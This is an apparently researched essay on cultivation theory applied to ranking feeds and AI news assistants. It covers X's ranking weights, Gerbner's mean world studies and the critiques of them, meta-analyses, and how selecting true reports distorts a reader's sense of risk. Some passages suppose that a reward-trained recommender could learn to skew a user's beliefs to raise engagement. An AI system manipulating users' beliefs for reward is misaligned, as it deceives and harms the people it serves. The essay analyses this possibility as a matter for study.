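# Cultivation effects when an AI system controls what a person sees of the world

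## What it means for a system to control what a person sees

Cultivation is the gradual shift of a person's beliefs about the world toward the picture presented by a source they use heavily. The communication scholar George Gerbner developed the idea in his work on American television, arguing that heavy viewers came to think the world was more dangerous than it was. Software now chooses much of what people see, a job that editors and television schedulers used to do, and some of it learns from its users' reactions.

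A nurse who works nights in a city of a million people might sleep through most of the day and read no newspaper. She scrolls through a social media feed on her breaks, and in the morning she asks an AI assistant for the news. Her information diet, meaning everything she sees, reads and hears about the world beyond her direct experience, comes almost entirely from these two sources. She has opinions about whether the buses are safe after dark, whether the schools are any good, and what people across the river think of people on her side, and those opinions rest on what the feed and the assistant passed along. If that picture is skewed, what happens to her beliefs, and to what she does because of them? And would a system built to hold her attention learn to skew the picture if certain beliefs about her city made her come back more often?

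### How a ranking system works

A ranking system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, usually by how it predicts the person will respond. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its ranking system, which makes it the easiest to follow step by step. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the "For You" feed backwards from the screen through roughly 615,000 lines of code. When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers whose posts resemble things the user has liked. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts older than 48 hours.

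A machine-learning model then estimates, for every remaining post, how likely this particular user is to react in each of several ways. In the documentation for its newer code, X (2026) lists fifteen reactions, from liking, replying and reposting to lingering on a post, following its author, or blocking the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

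score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The system puts the posts with the highest scores at the top, places advertisements between them, and adds whatever the user does next to the history that the model uses for its next predictions. These reactions are generally called engagement, which means measured use, such as clicks, replies, minutes spent and return visits.

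Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts about the user, whereas the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 version of the system, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose two posts are competing for the top of the nurse's feed. One announces a new library, and the model gives it a 20% chance of a like, 4% of a repost and 0.5% of a reply. The other reports a robbery, with chances of 4%, 2% and 1.5%. The robbery wins, 0.24 to 0.21, because people argue under robbery posts and replies carry so much weight. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed where they were, the library would now win, 0.17 to 0.12, without any change in the nurse or the city.

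### One answer instead of a list

A feed sorts posts but still shows them as a list, so a person can see who wrote each one, scroll past it, or notice that two neighboring posts contradict each other. A chatbot, or the AI summary now shown above many search results, returns a single piece of text. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) describe this as collapsing search, filtering, synthesis and presentation into one interface, and they worry that people lose the occasions when they would normally have compared sources.

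The system still selects what she sees when it writes an answer. If the nurse asks whether the number 14 bus is safe at night, the system has to decide which of perhaps forty reports to mention, which to put first, and whether to add how many passengers ride that bus without incident. She sees three sentences and perhaps some links, but not the thirty-seven reports that were left out. She chose the question, though, and she can ask another, which no feed allows in quite the same way. Her wording also affects the reply, so asking "is it safe" will give her a different picture of the city than asking "what attacks have there been".

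### Reward, policy and horizon

The ranking formula above forecasts and sorts, while other systems use reinforcement learning. The software observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that the designers set to rise when something they want happens, such as a click or a minute of viewing. The rule that leads from situations to actions is called the policy. Training gradually adjusts the policy so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. The method is attractive because nobody has to spell out how to earn the reward, but this also means that such systems sometimes earn it in ways that nobody intended.

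The horizon is how far into the future a system counts rewards when it chooses an action. Suppose a comedy clip would hold the nurse for ten minutes tonight. The first episode of a local crime series would hold her for only eight, but would make her inclined to stay one minute longer on each of the next six nights. A system with a horizon of one night picks the comedy, but one with a horizon of a week picks the crime series, because it gains fourteen minutes in total instead of ten. Designers often set the horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At 0.9, a minute tomorrow counts as 0.9 of a minute today, and a minute the day after counts as 0.81.

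Every term in X's published formula concerns a reaction to the current post, so the formula by itself accounts only for very short-term effects. But if a company's engineers keep adjusting the weights until return visits go up, the formula also comes to reflect a longer-term goal.

### Control as a matter of degree

A system's control over what a person sees is a matter of degree, since hardly anyone relies on a single source. It depends on how much of the person's information passes through the system, how closely the system tailors the material to that person, and how hard it is for the person to check it. Checking means finding out whether an item is true and also what the system left out, and the second is nearly always harder.

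A city newspaper scored low on all three. Its readers also had radio, neighbors and often a rival paper, and every subscriber got the same pages. Where there was a rival paper, readers could check it if they suspected the editor of leaving out or downplaying a story.

American network television in the 1970s took up a much larger share of what people saw. Three companies supplied most of what the country watched, and many households had the set on for hours every evening. The programs were not tailored to individual viewers at all, which made the medium easy to study. Gerbner's team could record a week of programs, count the violent acts, and know that the count held for everyone who tuned in.

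Researchers could study television by recording a common broadcast, but personalized feeds have no common broadcast to record. Two people sitting together get different feeds, and neither knows what the other sees. The share of a person's view of the world that the feed controls varies a great deal from person to person, and for most people it is probably smaller than television's was. A user can check a single post with a minute's search, but checking the selection would require the candidate posts that the system left out, which users never see.

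An assistant that reads everything on the user's behalf would sit at the far end of all three scales. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google expect future agents to gain access to email, calendars and personal documents, remember a user's history over long periods, and anticipate unstated needs. At that point even a message from a friend may reach the nurse as a line in a summary, and she would naturally check the summary by asking the assistant.

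Something similar already happens on a small scale. X has built its AI model, Grok, into the site, and users can call on it during a conversation. *Asking Grok* (2026) covers 169,137 such exchanges, in which people mostly wanted to get context or verify something. They were checking a feed with an assistant that belongs to the company that ranks the feed. Most of them did this only once, so it is hardly a habit yet.

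### How many people get their news this way

The nurse is still an unusual case. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in the countries it covers use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports no rise in the United States or Britain.

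Estimates of how many Americans get news from chatbots vary with the wording of the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, found that about half of adults use chatbots and 13% use them to get news. When Pew asked in 2025 how often people get news from chatbots, 2% answered "often" and 7% "sometimes" (*Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*). In a July 2026 Verasight poll of 1,690 adults, the figures were 4% and 15% (*AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source*, 2026). In the same poll, 75% got news from social media at least sometimes.

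AI summaries in search reach far more people than chatbots do as a news source. Six in ten American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read these summaries. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 54% of respondents across six countries had seen an AI answer to one of their searches in the past week. These answers appear above the links in an ordinary search, so people see them without choosing to use an AI system. Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media* reports that in December 2025, 36% of Americans said they go first to a news organization they prefer when news breaks, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot. Some of those who turn to a search engine will have read an AI summary.

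Of those who saw AI search answers in the six-country survey, 33% said they always or often click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Chatbot users may be a little more careful. Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news. That is nearly half of those users, though people often misreport their own habits. Clicking through doesn't settle every doubt, either. Among Americans who get news from chatbots, only 24% told Pew that they find it easy to determine what is true.

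### Three routes to a distorted picture

Ranking can give the nurse a skewed picture of the city without anyone intending it. Li and Gao give the example of posts that link to low-credibility websites. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on low-credibility posts and 46.4% on high-credibility ones. Because the ranking formula adds all engagement together, plenty of quick likes and reposts can make up for the missing replies and still push a post up. In a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election, changing the formula's weights did little to close the gap in exposure, and sometimes widened it. Holding a post back until the model also predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow the gap. These results are weaker evidence than a trial on the live site would be.

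The distortion can also be a strategy that the system has learned. The system shows the nurse more crime because doing so changes what she believes about the city, and those beliefs make her engage more next month. Unlike a ranking formula with skewed output, this strategy requires a time horizon long enough to include next month's engagement, and training that has found the connection between her beliefs and the reward. Whether that is likely is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

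An operator may also deliberately favor some accounts. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 release, those multipliers are gone or sit in code that no longer runs, though the ranking model still receives the checkmark as an input. Selling reach is a commercial decision and need not be meant to change anyone's beliefs, but it affects whose posts about the city the nurse reads. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* recounts that critics have accused X's owner, Elon Musk, of raising the reach of his own account and those of his allies, and that under earlier management many conservatives believed Twitter was limiting their reach.

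The three can look exactly alike from outside. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports on 1,120 synthetic accounts that ran on X during the 2024 election. The "For You" feed carried more toxic, political and right-leaning posts than the plain feed of followed accounts. It raised toxic content by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts and made no significant difference for right-leaning ones. Perhaps left-leaning users reply to toxic posts more often and the formula ranks posts higher when they get replies. Perhaps somebody deliberately changed the ranking. Measuring the feed's output cannot show which explanation is right, and the published code helps only partly. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where the running system depends on something missing from the 2025 release, including the ranking model and the values of its 30 weights. X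 has since published weights, but they do not explain how the model arrives at its forecasts. Anyone who wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause, because a new formula could remove a side effect but would not help if the owner likes the result.

None of the three routes requires a false statement, because each can work by selecting which true items a person sees. A city of a million can easily supply one real robbery for every day of the year, and a feed could show the nurse all of them. If she checked the 365 reports, she would find every one accurate. But she would have no reports to check about the people who weren't robbed, who outnumbered the victims by about 2,700 to one if each robbery had one victim.

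## Cultivation theory and the mean world syndrome

A person who saw one true report of a robbery every day for a year could easily come to think that robbery was common and strangers were best avoided. Gerbner expected a similar effect from television, even though most of what he studied was fiction. He argued that people who watch thousands of hours of detective series, even with no intention of learning about crime, pick up a sense of how often people get hurt, who hurts them, and whether it is wise to trust anyone.

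Gerbner and his colleagues used the term "mean world syndrome" for the belief that the world is more dangerous and people less trustworthy than they really are. They linked this belief to heavy television viewing. Gerbner's worry was partly political. In 1981 he told a congressional subcommittee that "fearful people are more dependent, more easily manipulated and controlled" (quoted in Jamieson and Romer, 2014, *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*).

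The mean world syndrome mixes two kinds of belief that later researchers separated. First-order beliefs are estimates of how common something is, such as the share of people who are victims of violence in a year. Second-order beliefs are general attitudes, such as mistrust or fear. Chan and Liang (2023), in *Television Continues to Cultivate Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, describe the first kind as factual and the second as evaluative. Someone might estimate their city's robbery rate correctly and still fear the walk from the bus stop, or estimate it ten times too high and not mind the walk.

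### Counting violence on television

Gerbner's Cultural Indicators project began in 1967–68 with a study for a national commission on violence. The project had two parts. In message system analysis, researchers recorded what television showed. In cultivation analysis, they compared the beliefs of people who watched little television with those of people who watched a lot. *Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes both in detail.

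Each fall the team videotaped a week of network drama, including films and cartoons, from the evening and weekend daytime schedules. Between 12 and 16 coders trained for about four weeks and then worked in pairs, and two pairs coded each program separately. They counted an incident as violent if somebody used physical force to hurt or kill, or credibly threatened to. Verbal abuse and idle threats didn't count. Slapstick did, and so did accidents and natural disasters, because a scriptwriter had decided that someone should get hurt. A cartoon character hit by a falling piano therefore added as much to the total as a murder victim. The team defended the rule by arguing that viewers can learn from violence in any setting.

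The coders' figures went into a Violence Index:

index = % of programs with violence + 2 × violent acts per program + 2 × violent acts per hour + % of major characters in violence + % of major characters in killing

For the fall of 1979, the index came to 81.0 + 10.0 + 16.2 + 62.7 + about 4, or 174. The sum mixes percentages with rates, so it is only useful for comparing how violent different seasons were. The index varied little between 1967 and 1979, staying between 166 and 204, and about 80% of programs contained some violence. Children's weekend programs had 17.6 violent acts an hour, compared with 5.2 in the evening. This consistency across seasons mattered to Gerbner because a source can shift beliefs gradually only if it keeps showing roughly the same thing.

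*Cultivation Theory* (Callanan and Rosenberger, 2017) adds a third part to the project, the study of how media companies' policies shape what they broadcast. Gerbner thought companies seeking the largest possible audience would make much the same programs. Most later researchers have worked on the surveys instead.

### One survey question, worked through

To write a survey question, the team looked for a fact that differed between television and the real world. In evening drama from 1969 to 1976, 64% of major characters committed violence, suffered it, or both, or 30% with minor characters included. For the real world, the team used the 1970 Census figure of 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. They then asked people whether their chances of being involved in some kind of violence in any given week were "one in ten" or "one in a hundred". They called "one in ten" the television answer because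 it was closer to the world of the dramas.

Next they sorted respondents by how much television they watched. Light viewers watched less than two hours a day, and heavy viewers about four hours or more. The cultivation differential is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. If 60% of heavy viewers and 50% of light viewers chose "one in ten", the differential would be 10 points. They also asked whether the elderly were more likely than any other age group to be victims of violent crime, which they were not. The differential on this question was 13 points among people over 55 and −3 points among those under 30.

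The right answer to the "one in ten" question depends on which statistic one uses. In a footnote, Gerbner and colleagues give other rates, from 0.41 per 100 in police figures for 1973 up to 3.3 per 100 in a 1974 survey that asked people whether they had been victims. A rate of 0.32 per 100 is closer to one in a hundred than to one in ten. But 3.3 per 100 is about three times the lower answer and a third of the higher one, so in terms of ratios it is about equally close to both.

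Those rates are also yearly, while the question asks about a week. Spread over 52 weeks, 0.32 per 100 becomes roughly one in 16,000, and even 3.3 per 100 becomes only one in 1,600. By that reckoning, both answers on offer were far too high, including the one the team considered realistic. But "some kind of violence" covers things that no crime statistic includes, such as a shoving match outside a bar. The team also quote their 1979 question in two forms, one about how many people in 100 meet with violence and one about the respondent's own chances. The two forms may get different answers, because people often think a danger is greater for others than for themselves.

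The comparison between light and heavy viewers is still valid despite all this. If heavy viewers choose the higher number more often, the two groups differ, whatever the true rate is. But the answers can't show that heavy viewers have the facts wrong and light viewers have them right.

### The Mean World Index

To measure second-order beliefs, the team combined three questions from an older "faith in people" scale into the Mean World Index. Respondents said whether most people would take advantage of them or try to be fair, whether most people can be trusted or one can't be too careful, and whether people mostly try to help or look out for themselves.

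In national surveys from 1975 and 1978, heavy viewers were somewhat more mistrustful. Scores on the index had a correlation of 0.12 with hours of viewing, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The link shrank when the team controlled for education, income, race and other characteristics together, but it did not disappear.

The index can show that heavy viewers trust people less than light viewers do, but the definition of the mean world syndrome requires that they trust people too little. The index can't establish that, because no census records whether most people try to be fair. Light viewers, who on average had more money and schooling, may have been too trusting.

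### Dangerous neighborhoods and resonance

People who live in dangerous neighborhoods have good reason to be afraid. If they also stay home more and watch more television, viewing and fear will be correlated even if television doesn't cause fear. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald tested this explanation with a survey in Toronto, published in 1979. According to Jamieson and Romer's summary, heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once Doob and Macdonald controlled for the amount of crime in each neighborhood.

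Gerbner's team replied that, in the same survey, the link between viewing and fear had been strongest among people in high-crime parts of the city. The team argued that these people encountered violence both on the street and on television, and that the match made television more convincing. They called this resonance, meaning a stronger cultivation effect where a person's own surroundings match what the source shows. On this view, living in a high-crime neighborhood strengthens the effect of television rather than explaining it away.

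To look for resonance in their own data, the team used a 1979 national survey and an index of five questions about crime and danger. They had no crime figures for respondents' neighborhoods, so they used income instead, assuming that poorer city dwellers live in more dangerous areas. Viewing correlated with the index at 0.26 among low-income city dwellers and 0.05 among high-income city dwellers. With controls for education, age, race, sex, income and newspaper reading, these correlations fell to 0.13 and zero.

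This fits resonance, but it also fits a version of Doob and Macdonald's explanation. Some streets in a poor district are worse than others, and people on the worst streets may both stay in more and worry more. Income is too coarse a measure to distinguish one street from another. Answers to the five questions were also only weakly related. The index scored 0.34 on a standard measure of internal consistency, where researchers usually want at least 0.7.

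### Joint controls and mainstreaming

The sociologists Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch reanalyzed the national surveys that Gerbner had used. His team had often controlled for one characteristic at a time, for example by comparing people with the same level of schooling and then, separately, people of the same age. But each characteristic may explain only part of a link between viewing and beliefs. If income, schooling and age each account for a third of the link, some of it remains after controlling for any one of them, and none remains after controlling for all three together. When Hughes and Hirsch applied the controls jointly, the cultivation effects disappeared. Hirsch concluded in 1980 that the hypothesis remained "an interesting but unsupported speculation" (quoted in Chan and Liang).

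Gerbner's team replied that an overall figure of zero can hide movement in opposite directions. If watching more television brings otherwise different groups toward the same outlook, groups that start below it will rise and groups that start above it will fall, and the two changes may cancel in the average. The team called this convergence mainstreaming.

Their main example came from the question about weekly chances of violence. Among people with low incomes, 84% gave the television answer whether they watched a little or a lot. Among people with high incomes, only 62% of light viewers gave it, while heavy viewers came close to the low-income figure. So the large income gap among light viewers nearly disappeared among heavy viewers.

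Gerbner and colleagues mention another possible explanation, a ceiling effect. When 84% of a group already gives an answer, only 16% are left to change their minds, so an effect that is the same for everyone would look smaller in that group. A ceiling effect cannot explain a fall, however, so the better evidence for mainstreaming comes from groups where heavy viewing went with *less* of the attitude. Nonwhite respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents overall, but among them heavier viewing went with less mistrust (−0.10). The team found a similar fall (−0.09) on an index of sexist attitudes, and that one held up under joint controls. Both figures are small and come from roughly one-eighth of the sample.

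Applying several controls at once did not always eliminate the overall link either. In the 1979 survey, the correlation between viewing and the danger index was 0.16 without controls and 0.10 with seven applied together. Hughes and Hirsch were right that single controls had made the effect look bigger than it was, but in this survey joint controls did not remove it. None of the seven measured crime in the respondent's neighborhood, so Doob and Macdonald's objection still applied to the remaining correlation.

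### Whether any result could count against the theory

With both additions in place, Gerbner and colleagues wrote that "both positive and/or negative correlations" could be evidence of cultivation, depending on the group and where it started. A theory that gains support when a number goes up and gains support when it goes down is in some danger of not predicting anything. Take two groups whose light viewers hold different beliefs, and compare them with the heavy viewers in each group:

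| What the heavy viewers look like | How the theory accounts for it |
|---|---|
| Both groups are closer to the television answer by a similar amount | Cultivation |
| The gap between the groups is narrower | Mainstreaming |
| The gap is wider, because one group's surroundings match television | Resonance |
| Neither group differs from its light viewers | No cultivation, unless smaller groups inside them move in opposite directions |

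The 1979 survey shows how easily this can go wrong. In cities, the link between viewing and a sense of danger was stronger for people with low incomes, which the team explained by resonance. Outside the cities it was stronger for people with high incomes, 0.20 against 0.10, although they presumably lived in the safest places. Resonance can't explain that, but mainstreaming can, since comfortable people start out less fearful, so viewing can raise their fear more. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted which would apply where.

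The theory can still be tested if a researcher predicts in advance which group's views should shift and in which direction. Mainstreaming requires the views of heavy viewers from different groups to be closer to each other than those of light viewers are, and to be close to what television shows. If heavy viewers converged on some other outlook, that would count against it. If television changed what it showed, the direction of the link between viewing and beliefs should change too.

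Attitudes to homosexuality offer a test of this last kind, because American television's portrayal of gay people changed so much. Chan and Liang recount Larry Gross's analysis of a 1980 survey, when gay characters were either absent from television or crude stereotypes. Among light viewers, 74% of conservatives and 46% of liberals said that homosexuality was always wrong. Among heavy viewers, the figures were 86% and 77%. The gap between conservatives and liberals was therefore 9 points among heavy viewers, compared with 28 among light viewers, and heavy viewers in both groups were more disapproving, in line with television's portrayals at the time. By the 2020–21 season, 9.1% of characters in evening series were lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or queer, up from 1.3% in 2006–07, and most portrayals had become friendlier. Heavy viewing should therefore have begun to be associated with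 acceptance.

Chan and Liang checked this with 1,017 respondents to a 2022 national survey. Contrary to their hypothesis, they found no link in the whole sample between viewing and acceptance of same-sex relationships or same-sex marriage. Among conservatives, heavier viewers were more accepting of both. Women who watched more were also more accepting of the relationships, but not of marriage. The result for conservatives supports the theory, since it could have gone the other way, but the support would be stronger if Chan and Liang had singled out conservatives beforehand. They looked for convergence across six divides, including age, race and religion, on two attitudes, so they had twelve chances to find a pattern.

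### Fifty years of small correlations

Researchers have run hundreds of cultivation studies since the 1970s, and several teams have averaged their results in meta-analyses. Jamieson and Romer cite one from the 1990s by Michael Morgan, a member of Gerbner's team, which found an average correlation of 0.091. A much larger one, published by Erik Hermann, Morgan and James Shanahan in 2021, covered 3,842 effects from 406 samples and found an average of 0.107. Chan and Liang note that the average had held steady for five decades, through cable, video recorders and streaming. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) pooled 460 effects from 66 samples and found an average of 0.123.

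These numbers agree impressively well, so the link between viewing and belief is very unlikely to be a fluke of a few surveys. Still, there are two reasons for a little caution. Morgan worked on all three analyses, so none of them was done entirely by disinterested outsiders. Also, small samples gave larger effects than big ones in the 2021 analysis, as would happen if researchers tended not to publish small studies with disappointing results. The true average may be somewhat lower than 0.1.

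### What a correlation of 0.1 amounts to

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. The square of 0.1 is 0.01, so viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in belief between people.

For a single person this is next to nothing. If viewing and fear both follow the usual bell curve, the heavier viewer would be the more fearful one in about 53 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of people, compared with 50 if viewing and fear were unrelated. Nobody could usefully guess from the nurse's viewing hours whether she is afraid of the bus.

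The effect matters more across a population, because small shifts in many people add up. Suppose the whole correlation is causal, and every adult in a city of a million adults starts watching more by one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). In the 2022 survey that was three and a half hours a day, a large increase. Average fear would then rise by a tenth of a standard deviation. If 10% of adults were previously fearful enough to avoid going out at night, nearly 12% would be afterwards. That is about 19,000 more people, enough to affect restaurants and bus routes, and quite possibly a mayoral election. Almost none of them would have changed very much, because they were already close to being that fearful.

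The figure of 0.1 may also be too small, because people misjudge how many hours they watch and three questions measure mistrust only roughly. Such errors make any real link look weaker. Correcting for the unreliability of the Mean World Index alone would raise its correlation with viewing from 0.12 to about 0.15. Gerbner's team also made the more basic objection that the surveys had no unexposed group to compare with, since almost everyone in America watched television and even light viewers lived among people who watched it for hours. If television had made everyone in the country more fearful by the same amount, comparing light and heavy viewers would not have shown it. That is true, but an effect the comparison can't detect doesn't count as evidence for the theory.

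### Why most of these studies can't show cause

Jamieson and Romer point out that nearly all the research in the 1990s meta-analysis was cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned each person once and compared people with each other. A link found this way can arise because television makes people fearful, because fearful people stay in and watch television, or because something else, such as poverty or bad health, leads to both. Statistical controls help only with the third possibility, and only if the survey measured the right thing. Chan and Liang stress that cultivation researchers use the word "effect" in a purely statistical sense. However, the word suggests causation, and readers have often understood it that way.

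Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence. Gerbner's team followed 349 schoolchildren in New Jersey. Children who watched more television one year were more mistrustful and more worried about violence the next, even after the team allowed for their initial mistrust and worry, their IQ and their family background. But children who began with more fear and mistrust also went on to watch more. The team replied, correctly, that one influence does not rule out the other, so part of every cross-sectional correlation probably exists because fear leads people to watch more. Jamieson and Romer compared yearly changes in television violence with yearly changes in the country's fear of crime, rather than comparing individuals.

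If viewers learn about danger from television, those who watch a lot of crime drama should be the most afraid. *Life according to television* (Bilandzic and Rössler, 2004) reviewed nine survey studies that looked at crime programs separately, and seven found no positive link between watching them and believing that the world is full of crime. In most of the nine, some other kind of program was more strongly linked to such beliefs. Fearful people may prefer programs without gun violence, such as soap operas, or crime drama may be reassuring. Bilandzic and Rössler cite the psychologist Dolf Zillmann's point that the police in crime dramas nearly always catch the culprit, so a devoted viewer might think the streets are safer than they are.

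Supporters of the theory read the same pattern differently. Gerbner always maintained that television as a whole cultivates beliefs, not any single type of program, and in the 2021 meta-analysis total viewing predicted beliefs better than viewing of particular genres. But total viewing is also the measure most likely to reflect something else, such as living alone, being out of work, or being too frightened to leave the house. Other studies that Jamieson and Romer review tie fear of crime more to television news, especially local news, than to total viewing. It would make sense for news to have more influence than drama, because viewers know that news is about the real world.

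### When every viewer gets a different program

Bilandzic and Rössler set out two assumptions that allowed Gerbner to ignore what each person watched. The first was that television's content was much the same everywhere, because producers wanted to please the largest possible audience. The second was that people watched whatever was on when they had time, so no regular viewer could miss the main patterns. Critics such as the communication scholar James Potter objected that neither assumption was true even of ordinary television. The crime rates and occupations shown differ a good deal between genres, and viewers have favorites, with many more channels to choose from since cable arrived.

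A personalized feed breaks the first assumption, since two people may see no items in common. In *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape* (2026), by Boukes, Metzger and colleagues, Miriam Metzger lists cultivation among the classic theories whose premises algorithmic selection undercuts. But one person's beliefs can shift even if nobody else sees the same things, though that person's source has to be consistent from week to week. A feed that showed the nurse a robbery every day could lead her to see the world as mean, even if her neighbors saw no such stories. Mainstreaming, in which groups converge on one outlook, does require them to see roughly the same thing.

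So personalization threatens mainstreaming far more than it threatens the mean world syndrome. People with similar feeds might grow more alike while drifting further from everybody else. A ranking system may also favor one kind of material for everyone, such as posts that start arguments, so that users see different items with the same slant. Mark Boukes, who edited the collection, suspects something similar and argues that algorithms still lead the public toward a few dominant messages. The evidence from X is mixed, since the audit with synthetic accounts found a more toxic feed overall but a clear increase only for left-leaning accounts. Daniel Romer comments in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cumulative Exposure* that researchers have yet to fully appreciate mainstreaming. That seems especially relevant here, because researchers can't work out what heavy users should converge on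 without knowing what those users have in common.

Gerbner's content analysis is also hard to apply to feeds, because there is no common broadcast to record. Researchers would have to record each person's screen and compare it with that person's beliefs. Hermann and colleagues found larger effects in studies that asked about specific kinds of content than in studies of general social media use. That makes sense if two hours on social media means cooking videos for one person and street fights for another.

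The second assumption, unselective viewing, fails, but the viewer may not be the one selecting. Metzger describes a change from selective exposure, where people look for what suits them, to "selected exposure," where a system picks for them and they take it in passively. Like Gerbner's viewer, who watched whatever was on, these people don't choose what they see. Hermann and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that measured active use, which would fit with this if people who post and search depend less on what the system picks.

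Unlike television in 1975, a feed depends on what the particular person watching has done before. This could strengthen resonance. A network program could match a viewer's own street only by luck, whereas a ranking system that uses location can put crimes from the nurse's bus route at the top of her screen. No study in the meta-analyses shows that this happens at any scale, though location-based ranking and local crime reports are both common.

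It also makes the old problem of cause and effect worse. A fearful person in 1975 who wanted crime stories had to look for them. A feed will show more crime reports to a fearful person who lingers on a few, because the system predicts that they will linger again. Fear and exposure to crime reports would then go together even if the reports had no effect on anyone, which may explain part of the 0.123 for social media. If heavy users of a crime-filled feed were unusually afraid, a survey could not establish whether the feed had frightened them or they were already afraid and the ranking system had responded to their clicks.

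## How selected true reports change estimates of risk

How far a feed of true reports misleads the nurse depends on how unevenly it selects them. Suppose that 10,000 things worth reporting happen in her city in a month, and that 100 of them, or 1%, are violent. The feed shows her one in five of the violent events (20) and one in a hundred of the others (99). Of the 119 true reports she sees, 20, or 16.8%, are about violence.

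The selection weight measures this imbalance. It is how many times likelier the feed is to show one kind of event than another, relative to how often each occurs. Here it is 20, because one in five is twenty times one in a hundred. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, which compare the number of violent events with the number of all the others:

odds seen = selection weight × true odds

The true odds of violence are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 99 in the feed, or 20 reports of violence out of every 119 reports.

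### Working back to the true rate

Someone who knew the selection weight could divide the odds in the feed by it and recover the true odds. Someone who has to guess will be off by as much as the guess is. Four readers of the same feed might conclude:

| Selection weight the reader assumes | Odds after correcting | Share of events the reader thinks are violent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the feed is a fair sample) | 20 to 99 | 16.8% |
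| 5 | 4 to 99 | 3.9% |
| 20 (the true weight) | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.4 to 99 | 0.4% |

The reader who assumes 5 makes a large correction for the feed's bias toward violence, but still thinks violence is nearly four times as common as it is. The reader who assumes 50 corrects too much and thinks the city is safer than it is.

Reading more reports doesn't correct the estimate. After a year the nurse would have seen 240 violent reports out of 1,428, which is still 16.8%. A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from selection, so a heavy user only becomes more confident in the wrong number. Selection also exaggerates rare events by the largest factor. A weight of 20 raises a true share of one in a thousand to about 2% of the feed, almost twenty times the true figure, while it raises a true share of one half to 95%, which is less than double.

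Weights in real news can be far higher than 20. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) includes a count of the deaths reported in 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. The newspaper reported 278 homicides and 111 deaths from disease, none of them from diabetes, breast cancer or tuberculosis. Disease killed about 92 times as many Americans as homicide did at the time, so a homicide was about 230 times as likely to be reported as a death from disease.

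### Why a personal feed is harder to correct

Every buyer of the Eugene newspaper got the same pages, so one correction would have suited them all. Anyone with the official death statistics could have worked out that correction and told the others.

The nurse can't look up her selection weight, because no line of X's code sets it. It depends on the published weights for likes and replies, the model's predictions about her, and the posts available that day. She could calculate it by comparing her feed with the city's true rate of violence, but she only needs the weight because she doesn't know that rate.

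Her correction wouldn't work for someone with a different selection weight, either. A colleague who scrolls past crime stories might have a selection weight of 2, so that about 2% of her feed is violent. If a newspaper column advised everyone to divide the odds by 20, the nurse would get the right answer, but her colleague would conclude that only one event in a thousand was violent, a tenth of the true figure.

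The weight can also change from month to month. If the nurse lingers on a few robberies and her selection weight doubles to 40, violence will rise from 16.8% to 28.8% of her feed. If violence in the city doubles instead and the weight stays at 20, its share of her feed will rise to 29.0%. She could not tell from the feed which had happened, and a crime wave is the more natural explanation because she can't see the ranking system. A change to the formula, like the one X made in August 2026, might have a similar effect on many people at once.

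Cöster and Shehata (2024), in *From Cultivation to Self-Cultivation*, studied what happens when people choose the slant of their news. They coded 904 news items from Swedish outlets and surveyed 1,508 people in three rounds. Some outlets were established national ones, and others were "alternative" sites, which publish views that their readers find missing elsewhere. Many alternative sites cover crime repeatedly. Coverage of violent crime differed significantly between the two groups. Seeking out alternative news and believing that crime was getting worse reinforced each other over time, but use of traditional news and beliefs about crime did not. So a belief can lead people to a source with a different selection weight, which then strengthens the belief.

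### How memory adds a weight of its own

The worked example assumes that the nurse remembers and can count everything she has read. In practice, people rarely count when they want to know how common something is. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge this by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. But fame, drama and personal connections also make things easy to recall, so people using the shortcut will overestimate how common those things are.

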